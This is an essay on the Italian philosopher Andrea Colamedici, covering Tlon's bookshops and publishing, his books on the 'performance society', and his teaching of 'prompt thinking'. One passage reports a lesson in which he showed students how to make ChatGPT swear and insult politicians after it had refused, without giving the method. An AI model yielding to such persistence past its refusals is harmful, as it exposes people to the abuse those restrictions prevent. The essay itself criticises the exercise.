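# Andrea Colamedici: Italian philosopher and co-founder of Tlon

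## Training, theatre and the founding of Tlon

Andrea Colamedici, born in Rome in 1987, is an Italian philosopher, publisher and essayist. With the philosopher and writer Maura Gancitano he founded Tlon, a cultural project that comprises a school of philosophy, a publishing house, bookshops and events. Most readers outside Italy first heard of him in 2025, when he emerged as the creator of Jianwei Xun, the fictitious Hong Kong philosopher named on the cover of *Ipnocrazia* (*Hypnocracy*). Colamedici made the book with the generative AI programs ChatGPT and Claude, and it has since come out in French, Spanish and English. *Thinking the present*, Tlon's account of its research, lists Le Monde, The New York Times, Wired and El País among the publications that discussed the book.

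Little is documented about how Colamedici came to philosophy. Tlon's *Andrea Colamedici*, his official biography, lists many universities where he has taught or collaborated, but no university where he studied, no degree and no teachers. IULM University's *Andrea Colamedici*, a staff note from the Milan university where he taught social media theory, gives his birth year, profession and five fields of interest, including publishing and aesthetics, but no degree. Triennale Milano's *Andrea Colamedici and Maura Gancitano*, a short profile of the two founders, mentions no degree either. These omissions are not evidence that he lacks one. He held a research fellowship at the University of Foggia in 2024–2025, and Italian universities normally give such posts to graduates. "Philosopher" is not a protected title, and his public claim to it rests on his books, publishing and teaching.

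Colamedici's theatre work is only slightly better documented. *Un'erotica complessità. E se fossero le idee a sceglierti?* (Di Salvo, 2024), an interview for the design magazine *Graphicus*, introduced him as a philosopher, publisher, theatre director and actor who also teaches philosophy to children. The introduction gives no titles, companies or dates, so it does not show whether he worked in theatre before philosophy, or where he taught children. Tlon's biography of him lists one production, *Salveremo il mondo prima dell'alba* ("We will save the world before dawn") by the company Carrozzeria Orfeo, for which he was the philosophical consultant. The play is set in a space clinic that treats contemporary addictions.

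Colamedici told Di Salvo that he also learned to argue in the local branches of political parties. He counts himself among the last people to have gone to them, and remembers smoke, shared ideas and fierce disagreement. He distinguishes that kind of conflict, in which two people argue hard because they want to get somewhere together, from war. He uses that word for what happens on social media, where each side sees the other as a lunatic who must be got rid of. Tlon describes its mission in similar terms, as recovering an original way of doing philosophy "through dialogue and human encounter".

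### Philosophy as an art of living

The view of philosophy behind Tlon owes much to Pierre Hadot (1922–2010), a French historian of ancient thought. Hadot argued that the Greek and Roman schools treated philosophy first of all as a choice of how to live. Stoics and Epicureans learned doctrines that supported their way of life, and practised exercises such as examining the day's conduct or preparing for death. In his account, philosophy became mainly theoretical much later, when medieval universities made it a preparation for theology, and modern universities continued to train specialists who would train other specialists.

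Colamedici says that philosophy was an "art of living" before it was an "art of thinking". To explain what went wrong, he borrows an image from the French philosopher Simone Weil, in which the Greeks handed philosophy down as a bridge for reaching somewhere else, but people began to live on it. He compares building systems in which everything has its place to furnishing the bridge.

Colamedici still sees a need for rational argument. Di Salvo raised the scene in Plato's *Symposium* where the guests send the flute-girl away so that they can talk seriously. Colamedici thinks they were right, because a person needs solid rational ground first, but he also thinks the music should come back once the dialogue has reached its limits. He draws on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Colli, who, in Colamedici's telling, held that Socrates used dialogue to push reason to exhaustion so that, with the right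 partner, he could reach *nous*, a more direct kind of understanding. Colamedici adds Wittgenstein's image of a ladder that the climber can discard at the top, to make the point that only someone who has used the ladder can know it is no longer necessary.

Colamedici departs from Hadot in describing the ancient art of living as an art of accepting the absurdity of existence, which he says later philosophy tried to deny or reduce. The Stoics, who are central to Hadot's work, taught nearly the opposite, that a rational order runs through the cosmos and that living well means living in agreement with it. This sense of "absurd" comes from the twentieth century, above all from Albert Camus. Colamedici combines Hadot's idea of philosophy as practice with a modern view of the world as having no given meaning. The same view appears in an interview with the magazine The Italian Reve, where a speaker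 labelled "N", almost certainly Colamedici, argues that the institutions and values that used to help people bear the weight of life have collapsed. He says that wonder remains but is hard to sustain, and that people have to invent new stories to live by.

Tlon describes philosophy as "a practice of orientation rather than academic specialism". Its approach differs from academic philosophy more in purpose than in what it reads, since its press publishes demanding theorists and Colamedici works regularly with universities.

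Tlon's work is harder to distinguish from self-help, partly because it uses similar language. The Italian Reve gives Tlon's motto as "Philosophical education for personal growth". Tlon's *School of Philosophy and Imagination* presents philosophy as a tool for living better, and one of the founders' joint books is subtitled *A Manual for Personal Flourishing*. But self-help books usually offer a method for reaching a result, such as calm or success. Colamedici told Di Salvo that he wants something less comfortable, an attachment to complexity that keeps people both from being overwhelmed by the world and from believing that they can understand it completely. "N" also recommends forgetting about oneself, which is unusual advice for self-help, because constant self-concern wastes a great deal of energy. Tlon's publishers say their books are not "simplistic popularization", and that their books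 on spirituality are not "pop psychology" either. These are the publisher's descriptions of its own books, and readers can only test them book by book.

Hadot's work also sharpens an objection to popular philosophy of this kind. Ancient pupils joined a school and kept up its exercises, often for years, which is far more than reading a philosophical post between two others on Facebook or Instagram, which Tlon's founders have used since its early days. Gancitano replies in The Italian Reve that philosophy has to go to people, and that social media work as a first contact. A post provokes a question, and those who want to explore it further can turn to books and live meetings for a different connection. She grants that the platforms are toxic, and says that she and Colamedici often use them to criticise the platforms themselves. Her reply is fair if enough people go on to the books and meetings,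 but Tlon's audience figures, such as the fifty-five thousand newsletter readers it reports, measure only the first contact.

### The planet in Borges's story

Tlon takes its name from "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius", a short story that the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges published in 1940 and included in the collection *Ficciones* in 1944. The narrator and a friend find an article about a country called Uqbar in one copy of an encyclopedia, but not in other copies or anywhere else. According to the article, Uqbar's legends are all about imaginary regions, one of which is Tlön. The narrator later obtains a volume of an encyclopedia of Tlön, which describes it as a planet with its own languages, sciences and metaphysics. Its inhabitants do not believe that objects exist independently of minds, and their languages have no nouns. If two people look for a lost pencil, both may find one, because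 expecting to find it is enough to produce a duplicate, called a *hrön*.

A postscript, which Borges dated 1947, seven years into the future, explains that a secret society invented first the country and then the planet. The society worked over generations, eventually with an American millionaire's money. By then objects from Tlön have begun to appear in the ordinary world. The press spreads the encyclopedia's contents, schools teach Tlön's language and its harmonious history, and people forget their own past. The narrator expects the whole world to become Tlön in time.

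The founders say they chose the name because Borges's planet becomes real when people think it into existence. Tlon turns this into a hopeful slogan on its home page: "Ideas, thought together, can create a whole world". Borges's story is much darker. It appeared during the Second World War, and the narrator compares the planet's appeal to that of Nazism and other doctrines that had entranced people with a semblance of order. Even Tlon's epigraph, about a labyrinth "destined to be deciphered by men", comes from the passage on why humanity gives in to the planet. Colamedici and Gancitano acknowledge this darker side in their history of the project, where they call the planet "fictional (and dangerous)" and say it supplants reality "with brutality and sweetness".

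Colamedici returned to the same passage when Di Salvo asked about AI. He said generative AI accumulates an enormous quantity of material, reworks it and returns it according to the user's requests. (Strictly, the software works from patterns it has learned and does not look the material up.) He called the result a labyrinth that belongs to men and not to angels, a world people made to feel a little safer and to hear their own story told. The later case of Jianwei Xun, an invented author whom readers took for a real person, closely resembled Borges's plot.

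### From events in Rome to a publishing house and four bookshops

Tlon's own pages give different dates for its founding. Colamedici's official biography gives 2014, while the project's history and home page give 2015. Gancitano also gives 2015 in *Interview with Andrea Colamedici and Maura Gancitano (Tlon Editions)* (Pugno, 2024), published on a site that presents Italian publishing to readers abroad. The later date therefore has more support. Perhaps the two founders began working together in 2014 and held their first events a year later, but no page gives that explanation.

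Sources also differ on the number of founders. The biography credits only Colamedici and Gancitano, but Gancitano told Pugno that there was a third, Nicola Bonimelli. Tlon's own history credits Colamedici and Gancitano with conceiving the project and lists Bonimelli as co-founder and commercial director, which partly reconciles the two accounts. Bonimelli also manages events at two of the bookshops.

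Tlon's first activity was a series of cultural events in Rome, which Colamedici and Gancitano accompanied with philosophical posts on Facebook and later on Instagram. In February 2016 they started the publishing house Edizioni Tlon. Its first book by the two of them, a study of contemporary spirituality, came out that April. On 2 October 2016 the Libreria Teatro Tlon, a combined bookshop and theatre, opened at Via Federico Nansen 14 in Rome's Ostiense district. It stocks other Italian publishers' books alongside Tlon's, and according to Tlon's *Bookstores* it holds talks, seminars and performances daily. The shop gave the founders a physical place for their idea of philosophy as an encounter between people, and it is the clearest link between Tlon and Colamedici's background in the theatre.

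The other three shops are inside cultural institutions. Tlon Aleph has been in Rome's National Gallery of Modern and Contemporary Art since 2021. It is named after another Borges story, about a point in space from which all other points can be seen at once. Tlon also runs the bookshop of Villa Medici, the seat of the French Academy in Rome, and the Libreria Giovanni at the Fondazione Querini Stampalia in Venice. When Gancitano spoke to Pugno in December 2024, she mentioned only the two Roman museum shops, so the Venetian one probably came later.

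Edizioni Tlon now has more than two hundred titles, by its own count. Tlon sorts them into ten series, several with names out of Borges:

| Series | What it publishes |
|---|---|
| Numeri Primi | Gender studies and feminism |
| Planetari | Philosophy and contemporary thought |
| Planetari Big | Longer and more theoretical works |
| Hrönir | Extended philosophical essays |
| Soglie | Political and social essays |
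| Radici | Spirituality, symbolism and religious traditions |
| Finzioni | Italian and foreign fiction |
| Controcielo | Poetry |
| Tlon Aleph | Art catalogues and hybrid books |
| Uqbar | Ebooks and other digital productions |

The project's history also mentions Dardi, a series of pamphlets, and Urano, for current affairs.

Tlon's list includes the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, the American theorist Donna Haraway, the poets Anne Carson and Frank Bidart, and the novelist Tom Robbins. Gancitano explained this variety to Pugno with a phrase from the Italian publisher Roberto Calasso, who thought of a good catalogue as a serpent in which each book should be as different as possible from the others and still belong to one body. For Tlon, the catalogue has to unite the active life, meaning public debate and social problems, with the contemplative life, which concerns whatever in people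 lies outside history.

Edizioni Tlon has republished books that were no longer available in Italian shops, including Naomi Wolf's *The Beauty Myth* and Élisabeth Badinter's history of maternal love. Its big unexpected success was a new book, an essay by Jude Ellison S. Doyle on monstrous women in myth, horror and television, which appeared in Italian in 2021 and reached tens of thousands of readers by word of mouth. When Pugno asked which titles had done best, Gancitano first named *La società della performance* (2018), her own book with Colamedici about the exhaustion and loss of meaning in contemporary life.

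## The performance society and other ideas in the books

In *La società della performance*, Gancitano and Colamedici (2018) use "performance society" to mean a society in which anything a person does can count as a performance and so add to that person's reputation and visibility. This includes cooking and exercise as well as paid work. Everyone performs, and also watches and rates other people's performances. The subtitle, *Come uscire dalla caverna* ("How to escape the cave"), refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who take shadows on a wall for reality. Barbuglio (2022), a University of Padua degree thesis with the same title, quotes many of the book's main passages.

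### How a person becomes a brand

The argument starts from a loss of shared certainties. It draws on a reading of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu in which the upper classes used to decide what counted as culture and rewarded people who conformed to it. Mass media, faster travel and globalisation broke up that order. Institutions, jobs and relationships now dissolve and re-form quickly, a condition the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman called liquid. People can divorce without scandal or change careers many times. They also have fewer common reference points and rites of passage, so some look for small communities to belong to and others shut themselves in a bubble.

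Gancitano and Colamedici then argue that anyone with a social media profile becomes a brand, a project that needs constant promotion to survive. At first the profile has to resemble its owner, but over time the owner has to live up to the profile, and ordinary life becomes material for it. Reputation is now the sum of the ratings a person's performances receive, so one bad moment can stand for the whole person. They compare online shaming to the public punishments that, they say, Western countries abolished around the middle of the nineteenth century, though France guillotined people in public until 1939. They argue that people need to belong to a community and that nobody is psychologically equipped to bear exclusion on a global scale.

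Performances go stale quickly, so the project always needs new ones. Work and free time are no longer separate, because a hobby or a trip may be useful to the project, and other people's performances fill whatever free time remains. The authors also distinguish drives from feelings. A drive is an instinctive reaction that people vent on others, while feelings let them turn the same energy into considered action. People who want visibility have a reason to stir up drives for or against someone, because doing so brings more visibility than a long, complicated argument.

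In their last and most ambitious premise, they write that the performance society "accepts and nourishes everything that criticises it". Barbuglio illustrates this with the founders of social networks who are reluctant to let their own children use them, and whose interviews on the subject spread through the same networks. In their view, staying offline does not help, since everyone has an audience and a person without a profile has a small one. Viral criticism of social media is easy to find, but treating the premise as a general law makes the theory very hard to test, because both using social media and refusing to use them count as evidence for it.

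### Debord's spectacle and Han's achievement society

Gancitano and Colamedici clearly drew on *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967), by the French writer and filmmaker Guy Debord. They open with the same passage from Ludwig Feuerbach that Debord put at the head of his first chapter, about an age that prefers the copy to the original. They also adapt Debord's first sentence, which describes modern life as an immense accumulation of spectacles, by replacing spectacles with performances.

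According to Barbuglio, the position of the audience has changed since Debord. Television separated actors from viewers, whereas on social networks everyone is both. This difference is real, but it concerns only part of Debord's idea. BookBeat's *La società dello spettacolo*, an online bookseller's description of the Italian edition, treats the dominance of media images as only the most obvious and superficial aspect of the spectacle. Debord drew on Marx, and for him the spectacle was a relation between people under capitalism, in which commodities and images take the place of what people might do and decide for themselves. A viewer who starts posting videos on a company's platform is still part of that relation, so Debord could have treated the performance society as a later stage of the spectacle.

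Gancitano and Colamedici's ideas are closer to those of Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who writes in German. In *The Burnout Society* (2010), Han described an "achievement society" that has replaced prohibition with encouragement. Its members believe they can do anything and drive themselves harder than an employer would. They experience this as freedom and end up exhausted or depressed. Han's achievers can burn out without an audience, whereas Gancitano and Colamedici's performers depend on other people's attention. The difference narrows in Han's later books, where he also writes about voluntary self-exposure and the "like" button. According to Barnes & Noble's description of *La società della performance*, Gancitano and Colamedici continue the line of thought in Debord's book and in *Psychopolitics*, one of Han's later books. The description summarises their criticism as a series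 of replacements, such as self-display for self-expression and storytelling for narration.

A similar diagnosis had appeared in Italy a year earlier in *La società della prestazione*, a book by the sociologists Federico Chicchi and Anna Simone whose title is also the Italian translation of Han's term. In a review of the same name, Barile (2017) described a capitalism that has broken down the barriers between public and private, and between ethics and entertainment, and that produces unstable people whose distress ranges from depression to schizophrenia. Gancitano and Colamedici's main contribution was the figure of the performer, who is always also in someone else's audience.

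### A worker who promotes her own work

Suppose a freelance illustrator finishes a book cover at six and spends the evening filming her desk, posting sketches and answering comments, though no employer has told her to. Han's theory explains her stamina, because she believes she is building something of her own. The idea of the performance society better explains why she photographs her Sunday walk for followers who like to see where the drawings come from. It also explains why, when a post does badly, she feels that she is being judged rather than the drawing.

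Gancitano described this pressure to Morning Future, an online magazine about work. She cited a Tlon article that called LinkedIn an "exhibition of inauthenticity". People there try to look brilliant, she said, when they could be discussing real problems at work and giving each other advice. Because users see only what others choose to show, they develop what she calls "com-paranoia", paranoia caused by comparison.

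The illustrator, however, may post only because clients look for illustrators online, and may know well that the profile is not her. If an agent brought her enough commissions, she could stop, so her problem would be income more than identity. Customers rate a food-delivery rider's deliveries, but the rider has no public persona to look after. A teenager with a carefully kept profile may have no income at stake. Gancitano and Colamedici treat ratings, self-display and the blurring of work and leisure as one condition. That is accurate for an influencer, but many other people face these things separately and need different remedies. An agent could do more for the illustrator, and a union more for the rider, than a change of outlook could.

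### The way out of the cave

The book takes its structure from a Zen Buddhist series of ten pictures, in which a herdsman looks for a lost ox, tames it, forgets both the ox and himself, and finally returns to other people. The first of the ten chapters is headed "searching for the ox", and the title of the last means "re-entering the village with hands now open". Plato's freed prisoner also goes back down into the cave. For Gancitano and Colamedici, the way out leads back to other people, so deleting one's accounts would not be enough.

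They say they want to move readers to creativity, disobedience and "street philosophy" rather than indignation. One practice is to ask whether any given cultural product is a stimulant or a tranquilliser. A television series or a comic may teach people more about themselves than a work of high literature. They also picture the journey into the future as boarding an Ark. The old educated class refuses to board, while the "new barbarians", the novelist Alessandro Baricco's term for people at ease with digital life, bring nothing to share. The Ark needs passengers who can leave institutions behind but keep the memory of the past.

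Another proposal is to put vocation before talent. Talents are abilities that a society can use, and the performance society recognises the ones that serve production. In this view, vocation gives a life meaning and fullness. A Tlon post that Barbuglio quotes describes vocation as the feeling of being in the right place and doing exactly what one wants at this stage of life, which makes money and recognition superfluous. Barbuglio concludes that a person may sometimes be right to abandon a talent.

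Gancitano and Colamedici make a similar case for the sacred, by which they mean whatever people keep apart from ordinary life and cannot trade. They think New Age practices, which conflate inner search with the pursuit of happiness, express a real need for the sacred but offer an imitation of it. They had already written about the subject in their 2016 book *Tu non sei Dio* ("You are not God"). A passage from the book, posted by a reader on the book-rating site Goodreads, describes spirituality as a modern technique for governing people who escape the usual controls of leisure, sport, politics and religion.

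Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis. According to the opening chapter, people can no longer blame anyone for their condition, and only those who take responsibility for choosing according to their own desires are free. Han thinks a similar belief leads people to burn out and then blame themselves. Readers must also be quick, even if this makes them somewhat imprecise, and "madly in love" with what they do, including their projects at work. Yet the same chapter points out that a mostly white, male elite from the richest countries created smartphones and social networks in the same race for profit as before. If so, readers do have someone to blame, and political remedies matter at least as much as personal ones.

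Colamedici and Gancitano also spread their ideas on the platforms they criticise. Gancitano defends posts as a first contact. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't address their own premise that the performance society benefits from its critics.

### Big data, work and wonder

*L'alba dei nuovi dèi* ("The dawn of the new gods", 2021) takes a more hopeful view of digital life. It mainly argues that the present repeats a change Athens went through in the time of Socrates and Plato, when writing displaced speech and the world of myth declined. According to BookBeat, Colamedici and Gancitano compare the smartphone with the *hypomnemata*, notebooks that upset Greek life in Plato's day. They also compare online echo chambers with the Greek city-states, which excluded women, slaves and foreigners from citizenship. The new gods are big data, which people are building "in the laboratory"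 and which can know, predict and direct their desires. The book presents social media as an attempt to get beyond the isolated self and create a collective consciousness.

The comparison with notebooks has a precedent in Michel Foucault, who said in 1983 that the *hypomnemata* had been as disruptive as the arrival of the computer in private life. It is a useful reminder that people have worried about new media weakening memory since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, but it is a poor guide to scale, because only a minority of Athenians could read well, whereas smartphones reached billions of people in under twenty years. The comparison with gods is weaker. Big data is held by companies and governments, which, unlike gods, have legal obligations, and calling the data divine makes them seem less answerable than they are. Colamedici had also written about Plato on his own in *Il codice del mito* ("The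 code of myth", 2019), whose subtitle sets Plato's dream against the nightmare of the West.

*Ma chi me lo fa fare?* (2023) takes its title from an Italian idiom that means roughly "Why am I even doing this?". According to its subtitle, work has deceived people and the spell is ending. The deception concerns meaning, and the earlier distinction between talent and vocation suggests that it might arise because workers expect a vocation from employers who are paying for a talent.

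Gancitano told Morning Future that people who feel "not functional" at work have adopted an external standard that treats efficient production as a value. She recommends first asking what one wants from work and which values it cultivates. She also suggests recounting the day backwards, so that people see the results of their actions before their intentions and can check whether the two match. She credits Marcus Aurelius with the habit of recounting the day, although the best-known ancient description is in Seneca's *On Anger*.

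This critique is in tension with the 2018 advice to be madly in love with one's projects at work, and with part of Tlon's business. Tlon offers companies training in emotional education and the meaning of work, and lists Amazon, Google and two large Italian banks among its clients. Han, as Barbuglio summarises him, sees companies' interest in their employees' emotions as a way to raise productivity. Tlon's courses might instead encourage employees to question what their employers ask of them, but the client list doesn't show whether they do.

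*Botanica della meraviglia* ("Botany of wonder", 2025) presents wonder as the answer to exhaustion. The two authors had already written about wonder in *Lezioni di meraviglia* ("Lessons in wonder", 2017). Tlon describes the new book as an investigation of "practices of cultural resistance" at the end of the world. The interview in The Italian Reve gives some idea of what this means. "N", almost certainly Colamedici, said that Tlon wants to help people understand the ecological crisis and the need for degrowth "both externally and internally". He also described noticing a plant beside him and trying to work out whether it was real and what species it was. It was fake, but he still wondered what story it told.

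This kind of attention produces nothing that anyone can rate, so it stays outside the performance society unless someone posts about it. It may also keep people from despair. But a person can marvel at a forest and do nothing to protect it, so wonder is an adequate response to ecological crisis only if it leads to action.

### Editions, translations and readers

*Liberati della brava bambina* ("Free yourself from the good girl", 2019) uses eight stories to question the ideal of the well-behaved girl. *Prendila con filosofia* (2021) is a manual named after the Italian advice to take things philosophically, which for Gancitano means taking life lightly and seriously at the same time. According to BookBeat, *La responsabilità della rivolta* ("The responsibility of revolt") is an ebook transcript of Colamedici's live interview with the Argentine-born philosopher and psychoanalyst Miguel Benasayag,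 and the proceeds go to a children's hospital in Rome.

Tlon gives these details in its biography of Colamedici:

| Book | Year | Publisher | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu non sei Dio | 2016 | Edizioni Tlon | None listed |
| Lezioni di meraviglia | 2017 | Edizioni Tlon | None listed |
| La società della performance | 2018 | Edizioni Tlon | Chinese (forthcoming) |
| Liberati della brava bambina | 2019 | HarperCollins | Chinese, Korean |
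| Il codice del mito | 2019 | Mursia | None listed |
| Prendila con filosofia | 2021 | HarperCollins | Chinese, Spanish, Polish, Korean |
| L'alba dei nuovi dèi | 2021 | Mondadori | English (forthcoming) |
| La responsabilità della rivolta | 2021 | Edizioni Tlon | None listed |
| Ma chi me lo fa fare? | 2023 | HarperCollins | Chinese (forthcoming) |
| Botanica della meraviglia | 2025 | HarperCollins | Spanish, French (both forthcoming) |

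The copyright page of *La società della performance* confirms the book's publisher and year, and records a second edition in May 2019. Gancitano's speaker biography for the lecture series CreativeMornings matches Tlon's information on the 2016 and 2017 books. Tlon's own lists give different publishers for *Il gioco del pensiero* ("The game of thought", 2022). The biography lists the educational publisher Zanichelli, while the home page lists Edizioni Tlon. Only the home page includes *Filosofia (non) è noioso* ("Philosophy is (not) boring", 2024).

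Tlon calls *Liberati della brava bambina* "a publishing phenomenon" but gives no sales figure. On Goodreads, *Ma chi me lo fa fare?* averages 4.11 out of 5 from 1,079 ratings, *L'alba dei nuovi dèi* 3.90 from 308 and *Tu non sei Dio* 3.87 from 126. These are good scores, but they come from people who chose to read the books and rate them.

Barbuglio's thesis is a more informative response, though a sympathetic one. He grants that social media have also widened access to information and given people room to express themselves, then draws practical conclusions for schools. He argues that pupils need places where they can try things in front of the people in the room, without the risk of a phone turning the attempt into a public performance. They also need smaller classes, because a teacher with twenty or more pupils has little time to notice anyone's vocation.

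## Teaching, public speaking and prompt thinking

Colamedici does much of his public work at live events. On 19 January 2020 the Triennale, a design museum in Milan, hosted the Festa della Filosofia, a free festival that he and Gancitano created. Triennale Milano's *Festa della Filosofia* lists a programme from 10:30 am to 11 pm that combined talks with workshops and "physical and mental training". The museum called it a party to distinguish it from the usual philosophical conference. The pair also took the festival to Monk, a music venue in Rome. Tlon's *Events and Festivals* justifies the format by citing Socrates, who talked with friends at social gatherings, and Aristotle, who walked with his pupils. The festival therefore included philosophical walks.

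Italy went into its first Covid-19 lockdown seven weeks after the Milan festival. Tlon and the events agency Piano B responded with *Prendiamola con filosofia* ("Let's take it philosophically"), an online relay of talks, debates and concerts. SoloLibri's *Prendiamola con filosofia il 4 aprile* (2020) lists the programme of the second edition, which lasted twelve hours. Colamedici and Gancitano opened it, and the guests included the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Nancy Fraser and David Quammen, whose book *Spillover* is about how pandemics begin. SoloLibri and Tlon both report two million viewers for the first edition, but neither explains how the organisers counted them. Online figures often include people who watch for only a few seconds, so this one is a poor guide to how many followed a discussion.

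Tlon says the marathon began at the request of the Ministry of Health. Bea World Festival's *Prendiamola con Filosofia (Let's be philosophical)*, an entry in an events-industry showcase, does not mention the ministry. It reports six online dates and names BMW, Toyota, the energy company Enel and the bank UniCredit among the clients. Both accounts may be right, since companies can pay for an event that a ministry requested.

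Colamedici has been philosophical director of the Festival del Pensare Contemporaneo ("Festival of Contemporary Thinking") in Piacenza, northern Italy, since at least 2024, alongside its curator, Alessandro Fusacchia. The programme for the first edition listed more than fifty events in eight formats (Festival del Pensare Contemporaneo, 2023). The 2024 edition had eighty meetings and 24,000 attendances, according to *Verso il Festival 2025* (Festival del Pensare Contemporaneo, 2024). Its formats included "practical lessons in thinking" and philosophical concerts (Fondazione Golinelli, 2024).

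The festival's themes resemble those of the founders' books. Festival del Pensare Contemporaneo's *Vivere la meraviglia* (2024) presented wonder as a mixture of amazement and fright. Colamedici and Gancitano directed the 2025 edition. Festival del Pensare Contemporaneo's *Vite svelate* (2025) discussed how a life exposed by others might become one that reveals itself. It cited the American philosopher Judith Butler's view that vulnerability is the condition of being in the world at all. The theme was a more hopeful version of the founders' criticism of constant self-display.

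Colamedici and Gancitano's podcasts differ in purpose. *Scuola di Filosofie* ("School of Philosophies"), two seasons for Audible, covers more than twenty twentieth-century thinkers. Tlon's *Philosophy you can listen to* is billed as testing each philosophy in daily life instead of summarising it. *Pensare Europeo* ("Thinking European"), for the European Parliament, brings members of the parliament together with philosophers, activists, historians and artists to strengthen a sense of belonging to Europe. That aim assumes that people ought to feel they belong, which a philosopher might want to leave open.

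According to Tlon, Colamedici has also given two TEDx talks, one in Rome on the philosophy of AI and one in Barletta on art and AI. By then AI had become his main subject.

### The turn to AI

Colamedici teaches a course called Prompt Thinking at the Rome branch of the Istituto Europeo di Design (IED), a private design school. Neither Tlon nor Di Salvo says when it began. In July 2024 he told Di Salvo that in previous years many of his students had never heard of Midjourney, an image generator that opened to the public in the summer of 2022, so he was probably using such tools in class by 2023.

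Colamedici said the students were amazed when they first tried Midjourney, but the amazement disappeared after two or three lessons of typing a command and getting what they needed. He thinks wonder depends on discovering something and recognising one's own part in it, and that using AI in an automatic way removes both. In his view, people are left with the message that they are needed less and less, which affects them deeply.

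Università di Torino's *Il prompt thinking* (2024) announced a session with Colamedici on 14 March 2024, in the university's series on the impact and ethics of AI. This was probably the Turin seminar for teachers that he described to Di Salvo, where someone in the online audience asked how to learn something that keeps changing. He called the question intelligent but thought it reflected fear and a twentieth-century habit, on which schools rest, of learning something once and then only adding detail. Someone who learned to use ChatGPT in 2022 had to learn it again by 2024. Colamedici considers this the best part of using it, because it makes people practise what the French thinker Edgar Morin called learning to learn. Teachers with full timetables may reasonably see it as extra work.

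*L'algoritmo di Babele* ("The algorithm of Babel", 2024), which Colamedici wrote with the media scholar Simone Arcagni, looks for the origins of AI in much older stories. According to Bazzacco's *Algoritmo di Babele*, a bookseller's description, the book uses works from Homer and Plato to Isaac Asimov to reconstruct the "genetic code" of computing. Colamedici and Arcagni argue that myths about thinking machines are part of how society understands the technology. In their account, the tower of Babel has become an algorithm that combines the drive for new technology with the accumulation of knowledge, and nobody can avoid the challenge and threat it poses.

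Some of their examples fit today's software surprisingly well. Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* includes a machine that lets an ignorant person write books of philosophy by turning handles that shuffle words. In Kafka's "In the Penal Colony", an officer so admires an execution machine that he finally lies down in it himself. In their reading, the officer loses his humanity before the machine's mathematical splendour. Such stories are good evidence of what people have hoped and feared, and they can explain why a new program seems familiar or sinister, but they are less useful for judging what it can do. Swift's machine combines words at random, whereas a language model has learned which words are likely to follow others.

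### Prompt thinking and prompt engineering

A prompt is the request a person gives to a generative AI system. Prompt engineering means wording prompts to improve the output, for instance by supplying examples or specifying a format. Colamedici uses the term "prompt thinking" for treating the same activity as an exercise for the person asking. When Di Salvo asked why he taught it to designers, Colamedici replied that he was not a designer and would feel uneasy teaching what he did not know, but that he tried to know how to think a prompt.

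Suppose a student uses an AI program to make a poster for a play. As a prompt engineer, she states the size and style, compares several versions and stops when one is good enough. As a prompt thinker, she would also ask why the program gave her a red curtain and two masks, what she had left out of her prompt, and whether she wanted that image before she saw it. If she ends up drawing the poster by hand, the prompt engineering has failed, but she may understand her own idea better.

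Prompt thinking and prompt engineering overlap a good deal in practice. Colamedici says that a good prompt requires clear ideas about what one wants and how the system takes in requests, and that users should refine the result through a longer conversation. A prompt engineer would give the same advice. Ciotti (2026) goes further in *Parlare con le macchine*, proposing to treat prompt engineering itself as an epistemic skill, one that concerns how people come to know things. The two therefore differ mainly in purpose. Other people have also adopted the term "prompt thinking" or arrived at it separately. *Generative AI Applications for Enterprise* (Torrielli, 2026), a list of courses, includes a twenty-hour course at the University of Turin called "Prompt Engineering and Prompt Thinking".

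Colamedici's main argument is that anyone who wants to obtain something must learn to ask well, and that this is the principle of both philosophy and generative AI. The comparison holds for making a vague question precise, but it is weaker for what follows. Socrates questioned people to test whether their beliefs were consistent and often left them without an answer, whereas someone who prompts ChatGPT usually wants a result and nearly always gets one.

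He applied the method in one lesson at IED by having students try to make ChatGPT swear and attach insults or deadly sins to politicians' names. They failed at first, and then he explained how to do it and why. He wanted them to see that ChatGPT may be able to produce something even after refusing, and that getting it takes technique, patience and creativity. They also learned that one prompt can produce many different answers, depending partly on earlier conversations and partly on chance.

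The exercise undermines the idea that a chatbot is an authority. But it also teaches students to treat a program's restrictions as puzzles, and they could use the same skill to get around restrictions that protect people. Persistence is also risky because the chatbot may eventually produce what the user wants to hear, whether or not it is true. Students would need a second lesson on when to stop pushing.

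### Delegated thought and lost purpose

Colamedici told Di Salvo that the great risk of generative AI is that people will stop thinking and leave it to the machine. He connects this with a loss of purpose. Graphic designers who spent years mastering a pencil, a drawing tablet or Photoshop, for example, see a program do the work in seconds and ask what they are there for if a machine can do everything better without them. He says users should feel like creators of what happens, so that they don't passively submit to an intelligence that surpasses them.

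That may help a student's morale, but a designer who feels involved can still lose commissions. Colamedici acknowledged part of this problem, saying that AI needs regulation and that companies do not respect copyright or the rights of the people involved "in the slightest". He supported this by pointing to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and ended up making profits. That change is a fair reason for suspicion, though a non-profit can infringe copyright too. He proposed no specific rule. The European Union's AI Act, which became law that summer, requires companies that supply general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material, but does not guarantee artists payment.

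He also gave a deeper reason for not delegating in the interview. Drawing on Plato, he distinguished fantasy, which combines pieces other people have made, from imagination, which creates new ideas. Imagination requires a long search and then boredom, which gives an idea time to form. By his own description, generative AI belongs with fantasy because it reworks existing material. Its immediate answers also leave little time for boredom.

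Research published since then supports his worry and, to some extent, his remedy. In a field experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did much better during practice, but once they lost access they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for those without one. Within the AI group, developers who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who handed over the task, though they may have been stronger learners to begin with. The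 way people question AI therefore plausibly affects what they learn. However, neither experiment tested a course like Colamedici's, and the better results came from using AI in ways that preserved the learner's effort, which does not show that AI strengthens thinking.

### Two chatbots discuss philosophy

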